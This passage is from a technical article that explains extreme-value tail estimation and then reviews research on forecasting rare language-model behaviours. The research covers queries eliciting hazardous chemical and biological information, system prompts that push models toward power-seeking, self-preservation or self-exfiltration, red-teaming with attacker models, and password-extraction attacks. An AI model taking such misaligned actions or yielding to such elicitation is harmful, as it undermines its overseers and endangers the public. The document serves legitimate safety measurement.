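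Dependence between the observations themselves makes the estimated slope even less reliable. Gabaix and Ibragimov also simulated series in which each value retains 80 per cent of the previous one. With k = 50, the standard deviation of the estimated slope rose from 0.185 to 0.52, about twice what the √(2/k) formula gives. Environmental records often have this problem, since one storm can produce several of the highest hourly water levels. Tiago de Oliveira thinks such clusters rule out using the top k at all, and recommends yearly maxima instead. He adds that even for independent Gumbel data, yearly maxima are more efficient than the same number of top values. Hydrologists who want to keep more of the record usually take one peak from each storm, as in the harbour example.

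### The mean-excess estimator

The gaps can also be used to build a better estimator of the tail scale β. The i-th gap multiplied by i has mean β, so each of the k − 1 gaps provides a separate, equally reliable estimate, and the estimator averages them. In the example, the nine multiplied gaps are 0.35, 0.20, 0.51, 0.32, 0.40, 0.72, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.54, and their average is 0.40.

There is a shorter route to the same number. The multiplied gaps add up to the total amount by which the top nine values exceed the tenth, here 3.64, so the estimate is just the average excess over the lowest value kept:

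β̂ = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ(xᵢ − x_k), Q(n) = x_k + β̂·log(nk/m).

Least squares uses the same nine gaps but weights them very unevenly. In a regression of the score on log S, the gap between the first and second values gets 17 times the weight of the gap between the ninth and tenth, once each gap has been multiplied by its rank. A single unusual maximum can therefore change the slope of the line substantially.

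Aban and Meerschaert (2004), in *Generalized least-squares estimators for the thickness of heavy tails*, connect the two methods by building the correct means and correlations of the order statistics into linear regression. The result is the mean-excess estimator, which becomes the Hill estimator when applied to the logarithms of heavy-tailed data. They prove that for an exactly exponential tail, this estimator has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. Its relative standard error is 1/√(k − 1), or about 1/√k, and its variance is about half that of ordinary least squares.

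For the ten scores, the mean-excess forecast is 1.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.80 from least squares. The difference is well within the error of either method. Because the multiplied gaps are independent exponential variables, we can also calculate an exact confidence interval for the tail scale. If we treat the tenth score as the true 1-in-100 level, the 95 per cent interval for the forecast probability runs from 0.35 to 0.99.

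So the plain least-squares line is hard to justify on statistical efficiency. Its advantages are that it is easy to draw and explain, and that its estimates are more stable as k changes. When Aban and Meerschaert applied several estimators to 1,570 days of trading volume in Amazon shares, the plain least-squares estimates changed more smoothly with k than the efficient ones. They accept that some practitioners may prefer the smoother estimates despite their larger variance.

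### Plotting positions

With only ten points, the choice of plotting position can change the forecast considerably. The usual choices are i/m, i/(m + 1) and (i − 0.5)/m. For m = 1,000, the first two give nearly the same fit, because dividing by 1,001 instead of 1,000 doesn't change the slope and moves the intercept by only 0.001. Subtracting 0.5 has a much larger effect on the largest observations, and it halves the probability assigned to the very largest. In the example, this changes the slope to −2.77 and the intercept to −9.10, and the forecast for one query in 100,000 drops from 0.80 to 0.66.

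Subtracting a half from the rank puts each of the largest observations close to its average position. In an exponential sample of 1,000, a random value exceeds the expected largest value with probability 0.56/1,000, the expected second largest with probability 1.53/1,000, and the expected third largest with probability 2.52/1,000. These probabilities are very close to (i − 0.5)/m. Plotting the largest value at 1/1,000 puts it too high on the graph, which makes the fitted line too shallow and the forecast too high.

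Gabaix and Ibragimov prove that a shift of one half is optimal in that it removes the leading term of the bias. Without the shift, the slope is too shallow by a fraction of roughly (log k)²/(4k). In their simulations with k = 50 and a true slope of 1 (ignoring the sign), the estimated slope averaged 0.924 without the shift and 1.011 with it.

The bias is larger at k = 10. The distribution of the gaps implies that regressing the score on log(i/m) gives a tail scale that averages 1.21 times the true one. Using log((i − 0.5)/m) instead lowers the average to 0.97 times the true scale and reduces the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.40 of the true scale.

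The position i/(m + 1) is also justified, because it is the average probability of exceeding the i-th largest value, whatever the distribution. On a log scale, (i − 0.5)/m is close to the average of log S. *An Intuitive Curve-Fit Approach to Probability-Preserving Prediction of Extremes* (McRobie, 2014) uses (i − 0.5)/m to estimate the shape of the tail and i/(m + 1) to make predictions from it.

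### Which variable to regress on which

The procedure above regresses log S on the observed value, minimizing errors in log S. Aban and Meerschaert point out that regression conventionally puts the random quantity on the vertical axis. Here the observed values are random and the plotting positions are fixed in advance, which is a reason to regress the value on log S instead.

Swapping the two variables in the regression rarely matters much. The two resulting tail scales differ by a factor equal to the squared correlation between the variables, which is nearly always close to 1 for sorted data. In the example, the swap moves the forecast from 0.80 to 0.79. Gabaix and Ibragimov show that both versions have the same standard error and the same size of bias, to leading order.

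Another variant, recommended in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024), forces the line through the lower end of the fitted range, where the survival probability is known, and estimates only the slope. A freely fitted line generally assigns the wrong total probability to the values above that point. According to the paper, the restriction also makes the estimate more efficient, at least in large samples. For the ten scores, forcing the line through the tenth at a probability of 0.01 leaves the forecast at 0.80, because the free line already passed very close to that point.

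### How many observations to keep

A larger k reduces the random error, but slowly. The least-squares slope needs 200 observations to bring its relative error down to 10 per cent, and the mean-excess estimator needs about 100. A larger k also lowers the threshold, which increases the bias.

That bias can be large for normally distributed data. Suppose the mean-excess method is used to forecast Q(100,000), which is truly 4.26, from samples of 1,000 standard normal values. With k = 10, the forecasts centre on about 4.7, with a standard error of roughly 0.8. With k = 200, the standard error is only about 0.4, but the forecasts centre on 6.4. The larger k gives a narrower interval that is centred much too high, and the standard error formula does not account for this bias.

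A common aid in choosing k is to repeat the fit for every k and plot the estimated slope against k. According to Quantargo's published documentation for an R function that does this, the plot should stabilize at the right number of observations. The function starts at k = 5 by default. Tiago de Oliveira suggests taking the largest k for which the points still lie approximately on a straight line.

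Neither rule gives a definitive forecast when k is small. With only the top five scores from the example, the mean-excess forecast drops from 0.73 to 0.65, and the least-squares forecast drops from 0.80 to 0.78. The least-squares forecast changes less because its line depends so heavily on the gaps between the largest few scores that adding lower ones hardly affects it. Its stability is therefore not evidence of accuracy. Trying several values of k and keeping the most pleasing forecast is even riskier, so it is safer to fix the rule before looking at the result.

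### Fixing the shape at zero or estimating it

All the methods so far set the shape parameter γ to zero. The alternative is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses and estimate both γ and the scale from the data. This is close to useless with ten observations, although it avoids assuming a value for the parameter that matters most in long extrapolations.

When the true shape is zero, the maximum-likelihood estimate of γ has a standard error of about 1/√k, which is 0.32 at k = 10. (This is a large-sample formula, so it is only a rough guide here.) Suppose the target is a thousand times rarer than the threshold, as it is in the example, where the threshold is the 1-in-100 level and the target the 1-in-100,000 level. The quantile formula that Engelke and colleagues give for a free shape makes the rise above the threshold (1000^γ − 1)/γ scale units:

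| Shape used | Rise above the threshold, in scale units | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| −0.32 (one standard error below zero) | 2.8 | 0.19 |
| 0 (fixed) | 6.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.32 (one standard error above zero) | 25 | 0.9998 |

The forecasts in the last column all use the mean-excess scale of 0.40 and range from barely above the worst query already seen to near certainty. With the shape fixed at zero, only the scale remains uncertain, and changing it by one standard error changes the rise from about 4.6 to 9.2 units.

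The narrower range is correct only if the shape is close to zero. If the true γ is 0.2, the rise is 14.9 units, well above the fixed-shape method's range, and if it is −0.2, the rise is 3.7 units, below that range. Ten observations cannot distinguish these cases from an exponential tail. Separating a shape of 0.2 from zero by two standard errors takes about 100 observations above the threshold. Many members of the Gumbel domain have local shapes of that size or smaller at realistic thresholds, so a small sample will usually look compatible with a straight line whether or not the line extrapolates well.

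Extrapolating with an estimated shape as if it were known also tends to set levels too low. McRobie drew 10,000 samples of 20 values from generalized Pareto distributions with a wide range of shapes, estimated each sample's shape by least squares, and extrapolated to levels with return periods of up to 400 observations. Further draws generally exceeded those levels much more often than intended. He explains that when the true shape is zero, about half the samples yield a negative estimate, which gives the fitted tail an upper limit that new observations easily exceed. His remedy is to extrapolate with a shape larger than the estimate, by an amount that depends on the estimate and the target frequency. He found these amounts by trial and error, and they brought the exceedance frequencies very close to their targets.

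Fixing the shape is therefore easiest to justify when k is small and there is outside reason to expect an exponential tail, such as theory or experience with larger samples of the same kind. The case is weak with several hundred excesses. With a free shape, the range for a thousandfold extrapolation has already narrowed to between 5 and 10 scale units at k = 100, and leaving the shape free protects against a wrong assumption about it. For values of k in between, it is sensible to keep the fixed-shape forecast but show how much it depends on the chosen shape. For the ten scores, shapes of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 give forecasts of 0.32, 0.73 and 0.99.

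### Checking the straight line

The standard check is a quantile–quantile (Q–Q) plot of the observed values against the corresponding quantiles of an exponential distribution. If the tail is exponential, the points lie near a straight line whose slope is the tail scale. Kratz and Resnick describe the plot as a common way to judge the fit and to estimate location and scale, and they use it for both purposes with heavy-tailed data. The least-squares line is drawn on this same plot, except for the choice of axes.

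Even a poor model can appear to fit such plots well, because sorted values always rise steadily and their errors accumulate smoothly. Regression software overstates the fit for the same reason. The gaps between successive values provide a stricter test. Once multiplied by their ranks, they should scatter around a constant with no trend. If these scaled gaps shrink towards the largest observations, the tail scale is falling, as it does for the normal distribution, and the line will overshoot; if they grow, it will fall short.

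In the example, the four gaps nearest the top average 0.35 and the other five average 0.45. The tail scale may be falling, but the difference is less than half its standard error. A sample this small could pass the test even if the tail had either kind of curvature.

McRobie plots the data to show the tail's shape. He measures how far each value lies above the (k/2)-th largest, in units of the distance between the (k/2)-th and the k-th. This removes the location and scale, leaving only the shape. On his axes, an exponential tail follows a straight diagonal, heavy tails lie above it, and tails with an upper limit lie below it. In the example, the largest score lies 2.1 units above the fifth. His approximation gives 2.3 for an exponential tail, 4.2 for a shape of 0.5 and 1.3 for a shape of −0.5. The top score is therefore slightly closer to the others than the straight line implies, which agrees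 with the gaps.

These plots can reveal a bend within the sample, but not one further out, like the one in de Valk's normal example.

### From a fitted quantile to a prediction

Many users want to predict the largest future value, which is different from estimating Q(n). In *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) distinguish uncertainty about an estimate from the randomness of future events. A confidence interval for a quantile covers only the uncertainty about the estimate.

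Even if the fitted line in the example were exactly right, the largest score among 100,000 new queries would vary, following a Gumbel distribution with scale 0.45. The middle 90 per cent of that distribution corresponds to elicitation probabilities from 0.69 to 0.94. The maximum has a 63 per cent chance of exceeding Q(100,000), so Q(n) is a somewhat low estimate of the largest score among n queries. Uncertainty about the line adds to this variation.

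*Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (Johnston, 2025) describes another effect of estimation error. When an analyst puts an estimated tail scale into the quantile formula, too many values will exceed the resulting level on average over many samples, even if the quantile estimate is unbiased. Levels that are too low add more exceedances than levels that are too high prevent, because the exceedance probability cannot fall below zero. With 50 exponential observations and a target of one exceedance in 100 future values, the average is 1.22 exceedances.

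His solution is to average over the possible values of the tail scale instead of choosing one. He uses Bayes' theorem with a standard prior that favours no particular scale. Applied to the k − 1 excesses over the lowest value kept, with total T, this gives

Pr(excess > y) = (1 + y/T)^(−(k − 1)).

This is a Lomax distribution, a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape, here 1/9. So even if the tail is exactly exponential, a forecaster who does not know its scale should predict with a heavier tail. Johnston proves that the resulting levels are exceeded with the intended frequency on average, for any sample size and any true scale.

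The next table shows the results of applying the methods to the ten scores. The last column gives the average probability, over repeated samples of 1,000, that a new value exceeds the forecast of the 1-in-100,000 level if the tail is exactly exponential. Both regressions treat the score as the dependent variable, so this probability can be calculated exactly.

| Method | Forecast score | Elicitation probability | How often new values exceed such forecasts |
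|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, i/m | 1.46 | 0.79 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Least squares, (i − 0.5)/m | 0.84 | 0.65 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Mean excess | 1.15 | 0.73 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Johnston's predictive distribution | 2.56 | 0.93 | 1 in 100,000 |

The correction that makes the slope nearly unbiased also makes the forecasts less safe, because the upward bias of the simple i/m positions provides part of the margin needed for estimation error, though far from all of it. Subtracting the half or using the mean excess is best for estimating the tail scale, but a developer who wants a level that new queries will exceed only once in 100,000, on average, needs the much higher forecast in the last row.

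Johnston's guarantee for finite samples depends on the tail being exactly exponential. Padoan and Rizzelli criticize earlier work on prediction for treating limiting models as exact, since real excesses only approach the generalized Pareto form. Their predictive intervals allow the shape to vary, and they prove that the coverage tends to the stated level as the sample grows, under conditions on how quickly the tail approaches its limit. They apply the intervals to about 30 years each of summer temperatures in Milan and daily losses on the Dow Jones index. An evaluation set with ten usable scores is much smaller than the large samples for which such proofs hold.

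## Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, published a test of how well a line through ten points extrapolates. They generated about 100,000 queries for each topic in their main experiments, fitted the line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries, and checked the forecasts against tens of thousands of other queries.

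Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. They typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model may answer billions a day, so a behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear in use. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had studied the narrower question of how often a small model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast whole classes of behaviour. They assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number.

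### Elicitation probabilities and the power law

A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a row has zero recorded failures, however close it came to complying. A query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour, measures that closeness. If p is one in 100 for one query and one in a billion for another, a tester who reads a single answer to each will almost certainly see two refusals.

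The elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), rises with p and so keeps the queries in the same order. It is −3.03 when p is one in a billion, −1.53 when p is 1 in 100, 0.37 when p is a half and 4.60 when p is 99 per cent. On this scale the fitted line makes the extreme quantile rise in proportion to log n:

Q_ψ(n) = β log n + c,

where β is the tail scale and c is a constant. Since −log p = e^(−ψ), the corresponding quantile of p satisfies

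−log Q_p(n) = e^(−c) · n^(−β).

The negative log of the quantile, −log Q_p, follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 10^(−β).

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6. If the line continues, it shrinks by another quarter each time the query becomes ten times rarer. The forecast is then 10^(−4.5) for the 1-in-10,000 query and 10^(−3.4), or about 1 in 2,400, for the 1-in-100,000 query. The tail scale in this example is 0.125.

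### The analogy with training scaling laws

Jones and colleagues, who include Jared Kaplan, justify expecting a Gumbel tail by citing research on training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a model's test loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of real text, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent.

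With C for computing power, the two relationships look alike:

loss = A · C^(−α) and −log Q_p(n) = B · n^(−β).

Each has a negative log probability on the left and a power of the effort spent on the right.

The resemblance is weak evidence for a straight tail. Searching for the worst of n queries is optimization only in a loose sense, because the queries are independent, while each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous one. The highest of n elicitation probabilities depends only on how the probabilities are distributed across queries. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, their expected maximum is exactly linear in log n, so the proposed relationship is nearly the same as the straight line it is meant to explain.

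A similar power law is known to come from just such a distribution. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), including Erik Jones, studied models that make k attempts at each problem in a set. The negative log of the average success rate often falls as a power of k, both for mathematics problems and for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its own rules. But on any single problem, the same quantity falls exponentially. They prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the density of single-attempt success rates also follows a power law near zero. One of Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the pattern, because the attack succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget and there were no nearly impossible prompts to produce the power law.

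The straight line for rare behaviours imposes a comparable condition at the other end of the range. Rewriting log S(ψ) = aψ + b in terms of p gives

Pr(−log p < t) = e^b · t^(1/β),

so the share of queries with −log p below t has to shrink as a power of t. Many smooth distributions behave this way as p approaches 1, where −log p is nearly 1 − p. But the worst query in an evaluation of a well-guarded model may have a p of one in a million, which makes −log p about 14. No general result fixes the shape of the distribution there.

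Training laws also have limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the loss as a power law plus a floor, and treats the law as a local empirical model because its slope differs between regimes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but noted that the loss must level off before reaching zero. In forecasting, the equivalent of a floor would be a ceiling, well below 1, on the probability that any query elicits the behaviour. If that ceiling were 0.2, no score could exceed −0.48, but the line would eventually pass that value.

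The analogy is therefore a reason to try the line, but the case for relying on it comes from experiments. In a public summary, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which shallow measurements can miss, so the comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolating.

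### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk and derive a forecast of each from Q(n).

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. The forecast is Q_p(n) itself.

*Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, so it counts only queries that elicit the behaviour routinely. To forecast it, the analyst uses the fitted line to find the n′ for which Q_p(n′) = τ, and the frequency is 1/n′. In the worked example of the previous section, with a = −2.22 and b = −8.23, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37 and a frequency of about 1 in 8,500.

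*Aggregate risk* is the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model gives one answer to each of n queries, whose elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This depends on ordinary queries as well as the worst ones, so Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. For each simulated query, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and take the elicitation probability at that quantile. They take this value from the evaluation set if u is below 1 − 1/m, and from the extrapolated line otherwise.

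Aggregate risk can be high even when every query is nearly safe. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a behaviour, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. In the worked example, the worst query elicits the behaviour 16 per cent of the time. With one answer to each of the ten worst queries, there would be a 35 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and ten such sets of queries would raise that to 99 per cent.

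### Dangerous substances

The largest set of experiments covers 19 topics, ten on chemical substances and nine on biological ones. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out hazardous information. The researchers discarded any query that already contained the key term of the answer, because a real attacker would not know it. The simulated attackers do not adapt their queries to the model's replies.

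Sampling many answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so most of the experiments use probabilities that the model computes directly. One is the probability of a fixed answer that contains the information. It takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other wording of that answer. The probability of the answer's key term, given the words before it, also takes a single pass and is much higher, but it represents an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply.

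The log-normal baseline assumes that the scores are normally distributed and uses the mean and standard deviation of all m scores to calculate the expected maximum of n draws. Its forecast for the worst queries therefore depends mostly on ordinary ones, whereas the Gumbel-tail method fits only the ten highest scores.

The main metric is the average log error. The log error is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so a log error of 1 means that the forecast is ten times too high or too low. The next table also gives each average as a factor.

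| Measure | Gumbel-tail log error | As a factor | Log-normal log error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 47 | 2.37 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 6 | 3.66 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (m = 1,000) | 1.29 | 19 | 2.52 | 330 |

**Worst-query risk.** These tests use the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models (the versions before training in how to respond to users) give the fixed answer. The researchers divided each topic's queries into as many separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as would fit, with n between 10,000 and 90,000. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates between October 2025 and April 2026 for the public Claude models in the study, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the tests on Anthropic's platforms.

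The Gumbel-tail forecasts had an average error of a factor of 47, though 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. A developer using the method would thus usually get a fair forecast and occasionally a very bad one. Jones and colleagues also report that 86 per cent of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. They give that figure in their introduction and public summary, but 900 is not among the evaluation sizes in their detailed results.

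The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. A perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low about 63 per cent of the time, because the highest of n values exceeds Q(n) that often. The method is therefore more biased towards overestimation than it appears when compared with 50 per cent, the rate Jones and colleagues take as the mark of an unbiased method.

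Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain part of this tendency in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They infer from the points in a published figure that Jones and colleagues used the plotting position i/(m + 1), which with ten scores biases the forecast upwards much as i/m does. For a developer, an overestimate is usually less dangerous than an underestimate, though it may lead to unnecessary restrictions.

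Adding evaluation queries helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. Averaged over all deployment sizes, raising the number of queries m from 100 to 1,000 cut the method's log error from 2.02 to 1.34, or from a factor of about 105 to about 22. The baseline's log error fell by only 0.08. With a larger m, the ten highest scores lie further out in the tail, whereas the baseline only gets a more precise estimate of average behaviour. The table shows the log errors at two deployment sizes.

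| Evaluation queries (m) | Gumbel-tail, n = 10,000 | Gumbel-tail, n = 80,000 | Log-normal, n = 10,000 | Log-normal, n = 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 2.10 | 2.61 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 2.64 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 2.10 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.43 | 2.03 | 2.54 |

The baseline was slightly more accurate with 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, but its errors grew steadily with the number of deployment queries, n. Jones and colleagues write that the Gumbel-tail method also degrades, but more gradually. However, its errors show no consistent trend, and at n = 90,000 they are the lowest or nearly the lowest for most evaluation sizes. Chance may explain much of this. When n is 50,000 or more, 100,000 queries provide only one pair of evaluation and deployment sets per topic and model, so each average rests on at most 76 forecasts. The deployment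 sizes also span only a factor of nine, a short range on a log scale.

Forecasts of behaviour frequency use the key term rather than a fixed answer, because fixed answers rarely have high probabilities. The researchers drew 1,000 random evaluation sets per topic and set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They made a forecast only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold, because a developer could otherwise expect to see such queries during evaluation.

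The two methods differ most on this measure. A normal tail falls so quickly that a modest error in the level becomes a large error in the frequency. For example, a normal variable exceeds 4.3 standard deviations about once in 100,000 draws but exceeds 5.2 only once in ten million. With more data, the baseline's log error rose from 3.31 at m = 100 to 4.04 at m = 1,000, probably because a larger m restricts the test to rarer behaviours, further out in the tail. The Gumbel-tail error fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76.

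Jones and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from many evaluation sets before comparing them with the true values. This cut the Gumbel-tail log error from 0.80 to 0.38, which corresponds to being off by a factor of 2.4, but left the baseline's error at 3.45. The baseline's error was therefore almost entirely systematic, while about half of the Gumbel-tail error came from chance variation in the ten highest scores, which a developer with a single evaluation set cannot average out.

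**Aggregate risk.** For each topic and setting, the researchers simulated ten deployments of up to 500,000 queries, drawing with replacement from the queries they had. Reusing queries makes the measured risk slightly too low for the largest deployments, because the rarest queries in a truly new set are missing. Starting from 1,000 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail log error rose from 1.14 at n = 10,000 to 1.36 at n = 500,000, and the baseline's from 2.31 to 2.69. (The appendix labels these figures as absolute errors, but an absolute error in a probability cannot exceed 1.)

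### A test with sampled answers

Developers want to know how often a model gives useful instructions in its own words, and the fixed answers and key terms are stand-ins for this. To approximate it, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key term anywhere. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 to each for topics where fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. They tested only topics on which every query in a first batch of 100 had an elicitation probability below 0.5. For many topics, but not all, the quantiles approached a straight line at large n.

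The mean absolute log error for worst-query risk is 0.172 in the main text, a factor of 1.5, but 0.12 in the appendix. The researchers could not fit the log-normal baseline because too many queries never produced the behaviour. They instead used the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set as the baseline forecast, which gave a log error of 0.47, a factor of three.

The most useful cases are those where no evaluation query reached 0.5 but some deployment query did. In these cases the log error was 0.15, compared with 0.73 for the evaluation maximum, and the method forecast a value above 0.5 in 75 per cent of them. This percentage measures how often the method gives a warning when one is needed. It doesn't account for false alarms, because a query crossed the threshold in every case counted.

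Much of the apparent improvement from a factor of 47 for fixed answers to a factor of 1.5 may come from the larger probabilities in this test, because the same error in the score produces a much larger log error when the probability is small. If the forecast score is 0.2 too high, a true probability of 10⁻⁸ becomes 10^(−6.55), a log error of 1.45, while a true probability of 0.50 becomes 0.57, a log error of 0.05. Some of the improvement may also come from the test's smaller deployment sets, which had at most 10,000 queries. Behaviour frequency, which does not depend on the size of p in this way, had a log error of 0.76, about the same as for key terms.

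Sampling takes the most computation in the realistic version. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or using importance sampling, which draws answers from a model more prone to the behaviour and reweights them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) later used importance sampling to match ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

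### Misaligned actions

A second group of experiments concerns system prompts and involves no attacker. Companies adapt language models with these standing instructions, which set the model's role and manner, and some of them might make a model more likely to act against its users' or developers' interests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 fields of work, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples.

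The same model then answered multiple-choice questions under these system prompts: 41 on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation and 33 on self-exfiltration, which means copying the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location. Each question had one misaligned action and one acceptable alternative. The elicitation probability is the probability of choosing the misaligned action, and the system prompt serves as the query.

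| Measure | Gumbel-tail absolute error | Gumbel-tail log error | Log-normal absolute error | Log-normal log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all questions | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Worst-query risk, no value above 0.5 in evaluation | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Worst-query risk, subsets of ten questions | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Behaviour frequency | – | 1.05 | – | 4.10 |

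Across all questions, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.15 and the baseline forecasts by about 1.3. Many of these forecasts are easy because some system prompt in the evaluation set has already made the misaligned action the more likely choice. When no prompt has done so, the factors are 1.5 and 1.9, so the Gumbel-tail method is still more accurate, but by less than the headline comparison of 0.05 with 0.12 suggests.

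The two methods were closest in accuracy on groups of questions. A model's answer to one question may depend on the wording, so Jones and colleagues also drew random subsets of ten questions about the same kind of action. For each system prompt they took the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum probability of the misaligned choice over the ten. Averaged over these three measures, the baseline had the smaller absolute error and the Gumbel-tail method the smaller log error. Fitting only the extremes thus improved accuracy little here, but the baseline underestimated the worst system prompt about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 21.5 per cent for the Gumbel-tail method.

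To forecast behaviour frequency, the researchers counted a system prompt as inducing a misaligned action when the elicitation probability exceeded 0.5, and used only evaluation sets with no such prompt. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of 11 and the baseline's by a factor of about 12,500. Unlike in the dangerous-substance tests, a larger evaluation set barely changed the Gumbel-tail log error, which was 1.05 at m = 100 and 1.03 at m = 1,000. Averaging over evaluation sets again halved this error, to 0.54, but raised the baseline's to 5.39.

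### Choosing a red-teaming model

The last experiment uses the forecasts to make a decision. Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers increasingly use other models to write those inputs. Suppose a red team has a fixed budget and wants the most effective query it can find. It can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer, possibly better ones with an expensive model.

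Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the cheap model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expensive one, and assumed that a Sonnet query costs 10, 20, 50 or 100 times as much. With a budget of 50,000 Haiku queries and a cost ratio of ten, the forecaster compares Q(50,000) for Haiku with Q(5,000) for Sonnet. Each forecast started from 100 to 1,000 queries per model. They left out combinations in which the red team could afford fewer Sonnet queries than it had already tested, and used 223 settings, most of those that remained.

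The forecasts identified the better model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing whichever model won more often. Many of the wrong choices made little difference, because the two options led to similar results. When the true worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

The forecasts in this experiment tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the length of the extrapolation. Haiku's forecast always extends further than Sonnet's, by a factor equal to the cost ratio, so this bias probably favours choosing Haiku. Correcting it could matter more when comparing two models than when judging one, because a slightly high forecast for a single model only makes the judgement more cautious.

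## What the language-model forecasts assume, and later tests

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on new queries from the same generator as the evaluation queries, and scored both sets the same way. A developer forecasting real misuse has to make further assumptions, some of which later studies have tested.

### Queries from the same source

Jones and colleagues kept the distribution of queries fixed to isolate the effect of scale, and left changes in the kind of query to later work. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, so that a developer could build an evaluation set from usage records or a small beta test. They acknowledge that people will put models to new uses and that attackers adapt. An attacker who reads a refusal and rewrites the request no longer draws at random from a fixed distribution, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to how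 far into the tail they will get.

Jones and colleagues argue that searching directly for the worst queries, an alternative to forecasting, can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by exploring the wrong kind of input. They also suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, gradually replacing the evaluation set with live queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum measured how a mismatch between evaluation and deployment queries affects forecast error. They used a password game in which a model is told never to reveal a secret password and each query tries to extract it. When evaluation and deployment queries came from the same mixture, the forecast of the highest leak probability had a root-mean-square error of 1.8 orders of magnitude. When the evaluation queries came only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment queries from four other families, the error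 rose to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

A developer cannot rule out this problem by checking that the two sets of scores look alike, because ordinary queries dominate the standard measures of distance between distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by those measures and still have extreme quantiles arbitrarily far apart once n is large enough.

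### Kinds of query missing from the sample

A forecast can fail in much the same way even when the distribution stays the same. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line is then fitted only to other prompts, and if their scores carry no information about the rare ones, no method of extrapolation can account for the rare ones.

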